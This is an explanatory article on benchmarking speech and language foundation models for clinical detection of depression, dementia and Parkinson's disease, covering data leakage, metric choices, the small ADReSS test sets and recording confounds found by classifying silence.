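# Benchmarking speech and language foundation models for clinical detection: preprocessing, fair comparison and reproducibility

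## What a clinical speech benchmark consists of

Clinical speech analysis is the attempt to detect an illness, or grade its severity, from a recording of someone talking. It is plausible because speaking takes a lot of coordination. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a speaker who forms a message, chooses and orders the words, and then uses more than 100 muscles to say them. Illnesses disturb this process at different points. Depressed people tend to say less, in a flatter voice. A stroke can leave someone struggling to find words. Parkinson's disease makes speech quiet and imprecise.

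Researchers used to measure such changes with hand-designed quantities like pitch variation or pause length. Many now start from a foundation model, a large neural network already trained on general data. A speech foundation model (also called an encoder) turns a recording into a list of numbers, its embedding. A language foundation model does the same for a transcript, or answers a written question about it. Training on patient data comes last. A benchmark tests these systems while holding constant the corpus (a collection of labelled recordings made under one protocol), the division of people into training and test sets, the cleaning of the audio and the score, so that a difference between two results comes from the models.

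### One recording, step by step

A clinical speech benchmark depends on the speaking task used to collect its recordings, and two studies of the same illness may measure different abilities if their tasks differ, whatever models they use. In E-DAIC, volunteers, some of them American military veterans, talk about their mood and daily life with an animated interviewer on a screen, in interviews of about 16 minutes. Depression shows in how long people pause, how fast they speak and how much they answer, all of which can be observed in a conversation. For dementia, the usual task is to describe a drawing, most often a kitchen scene known as the "Cookie Theft" picture. The speaker has to find words and put events in order, while the picture keeps the content roughly constant from person to person. Many Parkinson's corpora ask for a sustained "aah" on one breath, which involves almost no language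 and tests control of the breath and vocal folds.

The next component is the label, which in E-DAIC comes from the PHQ-8, an eight-question form with a total between 0 and 24. A total of 10 or more counts as depressed, but this can differ from a clinician's diagnosis. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) gives PHQ-8 totals for a German trial in which clinicians had also interviewed everyone. Of the 128 people whom the clinicians judged healthy, 31 scored 10 or more, and of the 127 patients with a total, 20 scored below 10, so the two methods disagreed on about one person in five. A nine-question version of the form agreed with the clinicians much better, so when and where people fill in the form may matter as much as the cut-off. Doctors' diagnoses can also be wrong. According to Ng and colleagues, the diagnosis of Parkinson's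 disease is inaccurate nearly half the time in the first five years.

To prepare the audio, *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of Toronto, resamples every file to 16,000 measurements per second, reduces it to one channel, normalises it and splits anything too long for the model. These steps are mostly routine, but they cannot undo the differences between recording devices. In COVID-19 Sounds, a corpus that people recorded on their own phones and computers, 2.6% of files arrived at 8,000 measurements per second and about 47% at 44,100 or more, according to *Applications of speech analysis in diseases’ assessment, prediction and diagnosis* (2026), a review of 124 studies. Resampling gives all the files the same format, but those that arrived at 8,000 still contain nothing above 4,000 hertz, and a model can detect this difference. Another common step,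 cutting out silence, risks deleting the pauses associated with depression.

The cleaned audio goes into an encoder such as WavLM. Microsoft trained the large version of WavLM, which has 316 million parameters, on about 94,000 hours of speech. This version outputs 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio, so the interview becomes some 48,000 lists of numbers, which pooling reduces to one. The simplest method, mean pooling, averages the lists over time. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025) uses attention pooling, which learns in training how much weight to give each moment. The numbers can come from any of the encoder's many layers, and nobody has found a layer that is best everywhere. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026), the best WavLM layer for detecting Parkinson's disease from rapidly repeated syllables was layer 24 in a German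 corpus, 22 in a Czech one and 1 in a Spanish one.

For text, a speech recogniser transcribes the interview, and a language model either turns the transcript into an embedding or answers a prompt about it. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) prompted an open-weight OpenAI model to estimate PHQ-8 answers and a probability of depression from each E-DAIC transcript.

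Either a small trained classifier computes a single number between 0 and 1 from the recording's embedding, or the language model outputs one directly. A threshold then turns that number into a yes or a no. The usual threshold is 0.5, which has no clinical basis. Ishikawa and Duke found that the cut-off on the language model's probabilities that worked best on the training participants averaged 0.15. The default would have given a "no" to everyone who scored between 0.15 and 0.5.

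### Frozen or fine-tuned

The classifier is often just one linear layer, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If the encoder's weights stay frozen, this setup is called a linear probe. Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights using the clinical recordings.

Small corpora favour linear probes over fine-tuning because probes have far fewer weights to train. E-DAIC has 163 training participants, or about 43 hours of interviews. A linear probe on WavLM trains 1,025 weights, about six per participant, while fine-tuning trains 316 million. With that many weights, a network can overfit, memorising the training voices and scoring perfectly on them but doing badly on new speakers. Bhalla and colleagues give this as a reason for probing, along with the fact that it takes less computing power. There is some evidence that keeping the encoder frozen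 loses little performance. In *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (2025), unfreezing the encoder HuBERT improved results only marginally. Extra pretraining helped when it used a speech corpus closer to the patients' recordings, but hurt when it used a collection of held "aah" sounds.

A linear probe measures only what one linear layer can extract from the embedding, which may be less than the embedding contains. A poor result therefore does not show that the encoder failed to capture information about the illness.

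### Who is in the test set

Many corpora contain several recordings of each person. If researchers split the recordings at random, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can then get the answer right by recognizing the voice. A speaker-independent split prevents this by keeping everyone in the training set out of the test set. Bhalla and colleagues discarded the official split of COVID-19 Sounds because it let speakers overlap, and made their own.

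Speaker overlap is one kind of leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the training or selection of a model. Leakage through selection is easier to overlook. In one analysis, *Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection* (2026) reports each encoder at the layer that scored highest on the test set. Choosing the best of two dozen layers this way partly selects for luck, which will not carry over to new patients. A second analysis in the same paper correctly chooses the layer on separate validation data. Ng and colleagues point out that repeated use of one test set has the same effect even if nobody trains on it, because researchers keep adjusting their models to whatever scores well there.

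A confound is something other than the illness that differs between patients and controls, such as the microphone, the room or the speakers' age. No train/test split removes it, because it is present in both sets. E-DAIC has a mild gender confound. Sadeghi and colleagues count 31 women among its 66 depressed participants and 74 among the other 209. The difference could easily be chance, but a program that only recognised women's voices would still do slightly better than guessing on this dataset.

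### The scores

The official E-DAIC test set has 56 people, 17 of whom are depressed. Suppose a classifier identifies 9 of the 17 (true positives, TP) and misses 8 (false negatives, FN). Of the 39 people who are not depressed, it labels 33 correctly (true negatives, TN) and 6 as depressed (false positives, FP). The last column of the table gives the scores for a program that always answers "not depressed".

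| Score | Formula | Example classifier | Always "not depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 42/56 = 0.75 | 39/56 = 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 9/17 = 0.53 | 0 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 33/39 = 0.85 | 1 |
| Unweighted average recall (UAR) | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| F1, depressed (positive class) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 18/32 = 0.56 | 0 |
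| F1, not depressed | 2TN / (2TN + FN + FP) | 66/80 = 0.825 | 78/95 = 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | plain mean of the two F1 scores | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Weighted F1 | mean of the two, weighted by class size (here 17 and 39) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The F1 of a class combines precision (the share of flagged people who are really depressed, here 9 of 15) with sensitivity, and it is low if either is low. The useless program trails the real classifier by only 0.05 in accuracy, because most people in the test set are healthy, but by 0.28 in macro F1. Weighted F1 behaves much more like accuracy, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) questions why anyone would prefer it to accuracy. For the same predictions, one paper could report a weighted F1 of 0.75 and another a macro F1 of 0.69.

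Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Some researchers average precision and sensitivity over the classes first and then combine the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found that this version can score classifiers that strongly favor one class far too highly. On E-DAIC, a classifier that correctly flags one of the 56 people and no one else has a macro F1 of 0.47 by the formula in the table and 0.65 by the other. The paper recommends the formula in the table.

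The test set is also small enough that one person can noticeably change the score. If the example classifier had correctly identified one more depressed person, its macro F1 would have risen from 0.69 to 0.72.

All of these scores depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It pairs every patient with every control, here 17 × 39 = 663 pairs, and counts how often the patient has the higher score:

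AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (patients × controls)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and the program with only one answer scores 0.5 because all its pairs are ties. The detector of women's voices would get about 0.56 on the whole of E-DAIC. The AUC of the example classifier cannot be calculated from its four counts, because they don't include the underlying scores. A clinic would still need to choose a threshold, so a high AUC does not guarantee good decisions. Benchmarks with many tasks often summarize results across them with a measure such as the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across tasks of one divided by the model's rank.

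### Why the field wants a common test

Most studies in this field are small. *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2025), a systematic review in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, covers 96 studies. Fifty had fewer than 100 participants, 83 were cross-sectional (they assessed people at one point in time), and most had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients and how they ran and interpreted the speech test. The pooled results still look good, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.83 for cognitive disorders, but they may be inflated. When Ng and colleagues plotted 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, reported accuracy fell as sample size grew, although more data should improve it. They attribute this mainly to leakage and to researchers' freedom in how they analyse the same data, made worse by publishing only the models that did well.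 The accuracies for detecting Parkinson's disease from speech in *Applications of speech analysis in diseases’ assessment, prediction and diagnosis* range from about 75% to 99%, but the recordings differ as well as the methods, so a reader can't tell which results are reliable by comparing them.

The direct benefit of a shared test is comparability, meaning that two numbers measure the same thing. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), a study of whether audio models can detect pain in a voice, does not directly compare its results with those of earlier supervised systems because its data split and tuning differ from theirs. Omitting the comparison is honest, but it leaves open whether the new approach is better. In *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of comparing results in their field to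 differences in datasets, languages, speech tasks, evaluation protocols and definitions of "early".

A result is reproducible if the same data and code give the same number again, and it generalises if it also holds for new people and new recordings. A reproducible result may not generalise. Ishikawa and Duke used another team's released prediction files to reconstruct exactly a macro F1 of 0.955 on ANDROIDS, an Italian depression corpus. They then ran the same pipeline on four other corpora without retraining, a test known as cross-corpus or zero-shot transfer, and it scored between 0.24 and 0.50. Part of that drop is expected because the pipeline processes transcripts with an Italian language model and the new corpora were in Chinese and English. But the half of the pipeline that uses only sound did not score above 0.65 on any of them either.

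## The ADReSS dementia challenges: one shared test set

In 2020, a group from the University of Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon University gave dementia researchers a shared test by running the ADReSS Challenge (Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech) at Interspeech, a speech technology conference. Most English-language studies already used recordings from the Pitt corpus, but their results were hard to compare because each team chose its own subset.

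### The Pitt corpus

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh recorded the corpus in the 1980s, as part of a long-term study of Alzheimer's disease. Both patients and controls described the Cookie Theft picture. Participants came back about once a year, so there are more recordings than people. TalkBank, which distributes the recordings through its DementiaBank archive, lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 whose diagnosis is unknown. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, count 552 picture descriptions, 309 from patients and 243 from controls.

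Studies differ in how much of this they use. *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (Niemelä, von Bonsdorff and colleagues, 2026) describes a common subset of 181 patients and 101 controls, but uses 291 people after adding later releases and dropping poor recordings and repeat visits. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024) cites one study with 85.4% accuracy using transcripts of 268 people in unbalanced groups, and another with 78.7% using audio of 164 people in balanced groups. Because the two studies also differ in size and balance, we can't tell from their scores whether transcripts work better than audio.

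With repeat visits, the same speaker can also appear in both the training and test sets. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* that earlier studies classified sessions rather than people.

Age is also a confound. In Sun and colleagues' breakdown, people aged 75 or over made 38% of the patients' recordings but 8% of the controls'. A program that ignored the audio and classified everyone aged 75 or over as a patient and everyone else as a control would have an unweighted average recall of 0.65.

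### How the organisers built ADReSS

The organisers chose 156 people from the Pitt corpus, 78 with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without, and took one recording from each. They matched the two groups by gender and five-year age band. For example, the training set has 6 men and 10 women aged 65 to 69 in each group. The age rule does no better than guessing on these data.

Matching patients and controls by age left people aged 80 or over out of ADReSS, because Pitt has 50 recordings of patients that old but only 5 of controls. Age is the main risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a good score on ADReSS is no evidence of how well a model would work for many of the people a clinic would want to test.

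The organisers then removed steady background noise and evened out the volume to reduce differences caused by things like microphone placement. Noise in the original recordings may itself hint at the diagnosis, a problem that *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) examines. According to Sun and colleagues, the organisers never released the noise-removal method, so nobody can treat a new patient's recording in exactly the same way. The organisers also supplied manual transcripts and a version of the audio cut into 4,077 short segments.

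Finally, the organisers split the people into 108 for training and 48 for testing, with equal numbers of patients and controls in each set. Teams submitted predictions for the test set, and the organisers, who held the labels, returned the scores.

The organisers gave teams a baseline to beat, using simple classifiers with little tuning. It classified 62.5% of the test set correctly from sound alone (30 of 48 people) and 75% from the manual transcripts (36 people). The organisers also reported cross-validation scores, for which they trained on 107 of the 108 training participants, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. The two kinds of score often differ. With one set of sound features, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) scored 47% in cross-validation and 73% on the test set, the best test result from sound alone. A team choosing its model on the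 training data, as it should, would have rejected this one because of its low cross-validation score.

### Forty people against thirty-nine

Thirty-four teams took part. One of them, from the Toronto company Winterlight Labs, compared Google's pretrained language model BERT with an older type of classifier, a support vector machine (Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues, 2020, *To BERT or Not To BERT*). The team fine-tuned BERT on the transcripts and trained the support vector machine on 10 features chosen from 509 hand-designed ones. BERT scored 83.3% on the test set and the support vector machine 81.3%. The team concluded that BERT outperforms the feature-based approach, but the difference was one person, with 40 classified correctly against 39.

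A confidence interval gives an idea of how far such a score could be from the accuracy the model would have on a very large number of similar people. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a common formula (the Wilson interval) is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 70% to 91% for 40 of 48 correct, and about 68% to 90% for 39 of 48. For the sound-only baseline, with 30 of 48 correct, it is 48% to 75%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing, although the organisers described their baselines as well above chance.

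Both models judged the same 48 people, so comparing them only on the people they disagree about is fairer than checking whether their intervals overlap. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. BERT's lead of 40 to 39 is the smallest possible when the number of disagreements is odd, so it is no evidence that BERT is better. Even if one model is right about everyone the other is right about, it needs six more correct, or 12.5 percentage points, before luck would produce a result this lopsided less than 5% of the time. Usually each model is right about some people the other gets wrong, and the lead must then be larger. If they disagree on 12 people, one model must be right about at least 10 of them, which is a lead of 8 people or 17 points.

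The best entry in 2020 scored 89.6%, classifying 43 of the 48 people correctly. This is clearly better than the sound-only baseline, whichever people each system got wrong. The lead over the transcript baseline is harder to judge, because the chance of a gap that large between equally good models is between 2% and 14%, depending on which people each got wrong. BERT classified 40 people correctly, and the winner's lead over it is too small to show that the winner is better, regardless of which people they got wrong. A test of 48 people can therefore separate a good system from a poor one, but it can't rank the good ones.

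Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test the difference for significance on the test set, since they had only one set of scores per model, and that the difference in cross-validation (81.8% against 79.6%) was not significant. Both models are now old, and their scores do not show what current systems can do. But researchers still use the same 48-person test set. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), for example, evaluates newer models on ADReSS and all three of its successors.

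### What the later challenges changed

| Challenge | Training data | Test data | Where the speakers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS (2020) | 108 people; cleaned audio and manual transcripts | 48 people | Pitt |
| ADReSSo (2021) | 166 recordings; cleaned audio only | 71 recordings | Pitt |
| ADReSS-M (2023) | 237 English recordings, uncleaned, and 8 Greek samples | 46 Greek speakers | Pitt for training, a Greek study for testing |
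| TAUKADIAL (2024) | 387 recordings of 129 people, in English and Mandarin | 120 recordings of 40 people | New groups in the United States and Taiwan |

The best systems in 2020 relied on manual transcripts, which a clinic would have to pay someone to make. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, therefore supplied audio without transcripts for ADReSSo and let teams use automatic speech recognition. Their baseline combined sound with automatic transcripts and scored 78.87% (56 of 71). The words were still more useful than the sound, even though the automatic transcripts had many errors. The best classifier on words alone got 55 people right, and the best on sound alone got 46. The larger test set improves precision only a little. A system that gets 59 of the 71 right, about the same accuracy as BERT in 2020, has an interval of 73% to 90%.

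ADReSS-M tested whether a model trained on English would work in Greek. *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2023) reports a baseline accuracy of 73.91%, or 34 of 46 people classified correctly. *An overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge* (Luz, Haider and colleagues) reports that the winning team classified 40 correctly and the runner-up 38, while the next three in the overall ranking did no better than the baseline. These results are encouraging for transfer between languages, but the recordings differed in other ways. The Greek speakers described a photograph of a lion and its cub instead of the kitchen scene, and only the English files were compressed.

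Patients and controls were also no longer matched for age in the Greek test set. According to the overview, the patients were on average nearly seven years older than the controls, compared with about three years in the English training set. The baseline and the runner-up both took age as an input, so some of their accuracy may have come from the age difference.

TAUKADIAL changed the illness as well as the languages. Its patients have mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves people able to live independently. They average 25.8 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common 30-point test of memory and thinking, and the controls average 29.1. Patients in the ADReSS training set averaged 17.0. Luz and colleagues (2024) report a baseline unweighted average recall of 59.2%, with an interval from 50.2% to 68.7%. The real uncertainty is probably larger,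 because the interval is about as wide as 120 unrelated recordings would give. Each person made three recordings, and a model that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify the others.

The baseline score may also overstate the system's performance. The baseline was the best of seven feature combinations on the test set but the worst in cross-validation, so its test score looks like luck. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists later systems with higher cross-validation scores on these data that also stayed below 60% on the test set.

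### Shared speakers

Three of the four datasets contain largely the same people, although their names suggest they are independent. ADReSS and ADReSSo together use 193 recordings of controls, and Pitt has only 104 control participants, so many of them must be in both. Sun and colleagues show spectrograms of one patient who appears in Pitt and in all three challenges built from it. High scores on both ADReSS and ADReSSo are therefore closer to one finding than two. Anyone who trains on one set and tests on the other also needs to check for people in both, because the test is not speaker-independent if any remain.

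ADReSSo may even include more than one recording of the same speaker. It has 115 control recordings, more than the number of people in Pitt's control group. Perhaps the organisers count as controls some people TalkBank lists under another heading. Otherwise, some controls appear more than once, and the 71 test recordings could come from fewer than 71 people. The organisers named repeated speakers as one of the biases they wanted to avoid.

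According to Sun and colleagues, the English training data in ADReSS-M are the same 237 recordings as in ADReSSo, without the noise removal. A model trained on these data has therefore been trained on ADReSSo's 71 test recordings, with their diagnoses as labels.

Because the recordings exist in both cleaned and uncleaned versions, researchers can test the effect of cleaning. Sun and colleagues had Kimi-Audio, a model that answers questions about sound, classify both versions of the 237 recordings without any training on them. Its macro F1 was 0.63 on the cleaned version and 0.70 on the uncleaned one, and it leaned towards classifying people as patients on the cleaned version. With two labelled examples in the prompt, the scores were nearly the same (0.65 and 0.64). Cleaning clearly changes the model's answers, but this comparison does not show that it always makes them worse.

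Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate set of English recordings. The classifier trained on uncleaned Pitt recordings did best. But Lu has only 56 recordings, so this ranking is about as uncertain as one on ADReSS. TAUKADIAL avoids the problem of shared speakers because all its recordings are new, although its English speakers also described the Cookie Theft picture.

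### Reusing a public test set

During a challenge, the organisers can limit how many times a team submits predictions. ADReSS-M and TAUKADIAL allowed up to five sets per task, all submitted together, and TAUKADIAL's rules require teams to report every attempt, not only the best. These limits end with the challenge. DementiaBank's *ADReSS 2020 Challenge* and *ADReSSo 2021 Challenge* pages now offer the test labels to members. With the labels, members can run the paired comparison that Balagopalan and colleagues could not, but they can also score as many versions of a model as they like.

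Picking the best of several model versions by their test scores can inflate the reported accuracy a lot on a test as small as ADReSS, which has 48 participants. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and their mistakes are independent. On average, a single version gets about 38 participants right, but the best of the 20 gets about 43, or 90%, which equals the winning score of 2020. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still come entirely from luck. Scores are inflated in the same way when many teams reuse the test set, and readers can't correct for this because nobody has a count of the attempts.

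Some researchers avoid the fixed test set. *Segment-Level Mandarin Chinese Speech-Based Cognitive Impairment Detection via an Autoencoder* (2026) merges TAUKADIAL's Mandarin training and test sets and runs cross-validation on the combined data, partly to reduce the bias of relying on one split. Statistically, this makes sense because the score rests on every Mandarin speaker instead of the few in the official test set. But the result can't be compared with scores on the official test set, and the challenge was created to allow that comparison.

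## Classifying silence: recordings that reveal the diagnosis

The background noise that the ADReSS organisers removed may differ between patients and controls. Researchers can check for this in a given corpus by cutting all speech out of each recording, joining what remains into one clip and labelling it with the participant's diagnosis. The clips contain hum, hiss, breathing and room sound, but no words. The researchers then train and test a classifier on the clips as they would on speech. If it separates patients from controls much better than chance, the recordings contain a clue to the diagnosis outside the speech, and a classifier trained on whole recordings can use that clue too.

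### The Pitt corpus with the speech removed

Liu, Feng and colleagues ran this test on the Pitt corpus in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. Clever Hans was a horse that people believed could do arithmetic, until an investigation found it was responding to its trainer's body language.

They first fine-tuned the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 on ordinary recordings, using the first 35 seconds of one recording per person. They measured accuracy by cross-validation, leaving out a fifth of the people each time. The model reached 97.2% on Pitt but only 80.7% on ADReSS, which consists of cleaned Pitt recordings. It reached 81% on a Mandarin corpus in which people at a Shanghai hospital described the same picture.

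Liu and colleagues then trained the model on the participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech. An interviewer's voice should contain little information about the participant's health, yet the model predicted the participant's diagnosis correctly for 83.1% of the Pitt recordings. On the Mandarin corpus it was correct for 64.1%, where always predicting "healthy" would be correct for about 59%. Liu and colleagues do not state whether the training data included the participants' speech from the same recordings. If it did, the model might have recognised individual recordings by their sound, but the Mandarin model would have had the same advantage.

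Finally, they used the timestamps in the transcripts to keep only the silences. The model classified 98.9% of the Pitt clips correctly (about 257 of 260), which is better than with the speech included. The table gives accuracies in percent, before and after Liu and colleagues denoised the audio and scaled its volume.

| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
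| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, denoised and scaled | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, denoised and scaled | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| ADReSS (already cleaned) | 80.7 | not tested | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo (already cleaned) | 77.7 | not tested | 61.3 |

Whether 57% or 63% is a high score depends on the proportion of patients in the dataset. Liu and colleagues drew their Pitt recordings from 168 patients and 99 controls, so always answering "patient" would be right about 63% of the time. After cleaning, classifying the silence in Pitt was no more accurate than that. The Mandarin silence test used only 65 recordings, so its 57.3% has a wide interval of roughly 45% to 68%, but this is still far below 98.9%. ADReSS has equal groups, and its 56.7% is within the range expected from guessing. The 61.3% on ADReSSo is slightly too high to be explained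 by guessing. The organisers' cleaning may have left a trace of the original noise, or some speakers may appear in both the training and test folds, since ADReSSo may include more than one recording of the same person.

The clue in Pitt's silences is also easy to detect. Liu and colleagues trained AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on hand-designed sound features of the silences. It reached 87.6% on Pitt and 55.5% on the Mandarin corpus. The researchers attribute the clue to background noise and other aspects of the recording environment, but do not identify which ones.

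This makes published scores hard to compare. Liu and colleagues list an earlier study that reached 94.2% on uncleaned Pitt recordings, but readers cannot tell how much of that score came from the recording environment. Sun and colleagues point out that DementiaBank distributes Pitt in noisy and denoised versions, and that many studies do not make clear which they used.

### Can silence be a symptom?

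Silence itself reflects the illness to some extent, which makes a high score on silence less concerning. People with dementia often pause to search for words, so a 2025 system cited by Sun and colleagues adds information about pauses to a language model. Dysarthria, slurred or weak speech caused by damage to the nerves or brain, can also affect breathing.

Joining the silences removes most of the information about pauses, including how long each one lasted, how many there were and where in the sentence they fell. Liu and colleagues deliberately left the durations out. A little information could survive because the joins may leave small clicks, and a clip made of many short gaps would have more of them than a clip made of a few long ones. These clicks seem very unlikely to explain the 98.9%, especially when the same procedure gave 57.3% in Mandarin.

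The silent segments still contain breathing, which might reveal the diagnosis. But the ADReSS patients are Pitt patients, and their silences gave only 56.7%. Breathing could explain the result on the original recordings only if the cleaning removed it along with the hum, and nobody has checked this. The interviewer test is stronger evidence, because the model could still predict the diagnosis when the interviewers, who were not ill, were speaking. To study pauses alone, a researcher could replace every gap with digital silence of the same length, which would keep the timing and remove the sound of the room.

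### UA-Speech and TORGO

Two years before the Pitt result, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, found the same problem in two English corpora of dysarthric speech. The corpora's creators intended them for training speech recognisers, which can benefit from varied recording conditions, but other researchers later used them to test whether a program can tell dysarthric speakers from controls.

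Schu and colleagues compared the signal-to-noise ratio of the patients' and controls' recordings, which is the power of the speech relative to the power of the background, in decibels. A difference of 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in power. In UA-Speech, the controls averaged 3.7 decibels and the patients −7.6, so the patients' speech was about 13 times weaker relative to the noise. In TORGO, the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the two groups were recorded in different rooms, because people with dysarthria may speak more quietly.

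They then trained seven published types of classifier separately on the speech and on the non-speech segments. They left one speaker out at a time for testing, so the scores cover all 28 speakers in UA-Speech and all 14 they used from TORGO. A support vector machine using a standard summary of the sound spectrum classified 81% of UA-Speech speakers correctly from speech and 100% from non-speech segments. On TORGO, the same method scored 60% from speech and 88.9% from non-speech segments. The best score from TORGO's non-speech segments was 100%, from a neural network that scored 71.1% on the speech.

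A small network trained on top of a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder scored 58.3% on the gaps in UA-Speech, while the fine-tuned version of the same encoder scored 97.6%. Schu and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoder is less susceptible to noise because it was pretrained on a lot of noisy speech. But the classifier that used it scored only 54.8% on the speech, and always answering "patient" gives 53.6%, so it had learned almost nothing from either the gaps or the speech.

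Even the gaps might reflect a symptom if someone turned up the recording level for a quiet speaker. The background would become louder too, so louder hiss would indicate a weak voice. This could explain a difference in the loudness of the noise, but not in the kind of noise. In the example spectrograms that Schu and colleagues show, the patient's recording has extra noise mostly at low frequencies in UA-Speech and at high frequencies in TORGO.

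Researchers still use both corpora. *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025) uses them to grade the severity of dysarthria. It cuts the silence before and after the speech in each UA-Speech recording, which reduces the patients' audio from about 66 hours to 35.88. This removes the longest stretches of background noise without speech, but the noise remains underneath the words.

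### Five more corpora

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined how common the problem is, using a depression corpus, TORGO, two Parkinson's corpora (NeuroVoz in Spanish and MDVR-KCL in English) and UCLASS, a corpus of people who stutter. They call the depression corpus DAIC-WOZ, but the 275 interviews they describe are from E-DAIC.

For each corpus, they trained the same classifier (boosted decision trees) separately on the whole recording, its first second, and the joined non-speech parts. They did this with three types of input features (two hand-designed sets and wav2vec 2.0 embeddings), on both raw and denoised audio. They trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest. The table shows the lowest and highest weighted F1 across the three feature types, and roughly how many people are in a 20% test set.

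| Corpus and target | Test speakers | Whole, raw | Silence, raw | Whole, denoised | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC, depression | 55 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.60–0.72 |
| TORGO, dysarthria | 3 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.71–0.74 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's | 22 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 7 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.54–0.87 |
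| UCLASS, recording site | 26 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.61–0.66 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that classifiers often do as well on silence as on the whole recording across all the datasets, and may therefore rely on confounds. On raw audio, silence matched or beat the whole recording in 8 of the 15 comparisons, but all 8 were on E-DAIC, TORGO and UCLASS. On denoised audio, it did so in 3 of 15.

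The E-DAIC result is much weaker than it looks. Of the 275 people, 209 are not depressed, and a program that always answers "not depressed" gets a weighted F1 of about 0.66:

F1 for "not depressed" = 2 × 209 / (2 × 209 + 66) = 0.86
F1 for "depressed" = 0
Weighted F1 = (209 × 0.86 + 66 × 0) / 275 = 0.66

The silence scores of 0.60 to 0.74 are spread around this value. If 13 of the 55 test participants are depressed, a classifier that flags five people and is right about three would miss ten of the thirteen and still score 0.74. Whole recordings score about the same as silence, at 0.61 to 0.75, mainly because neither version detects much depression. A shortcut would produce a high score on silence, and none of these scores is high.

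In another odd E-DAIC result, the classifier got the same score from the first second as from the whole recording for each of the three kinds of features (0.66, 0.75 and 0.74). Nobody speaks in the first second of 84% of these 16-minute interviews. This could happen if the classifier gives mostly the same answer whatever its input, or if there was a mistake in preparing the files.

TORGO provides better evidence because the result matches that of Schu and colleagues, although three test speakers are too few to say much about the exact scores. Jouaiti and Ma also calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, and found that measures of loudness had the most influence. Loudness depends on the microphone's distance and settings, but dysarthria also affects it, so either could explain its influence. When they scaled every recording to the same average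 power, the classifier relied on other features and its scores barely changed (0.83 on whole recordings and 0.92 on silence). Equalizing loudness evidently did not remove whatever distinguished the silences.

The two Parkinson's corpora gave different results. Raw silence in MDVR-KCL scored 0.46 to 0.59, close to chance, so the raw recordings show no sign of a shortcut. After denoising, silence scored 0.87 with one kind of features, but 0.60 and 0.54 with the other two. With seven people in the test set, I would call the 0.87 luck, except that the same features also scored 0.87 on the raw whole recordings. That score is equally doubtful because it comes from the same seven people.

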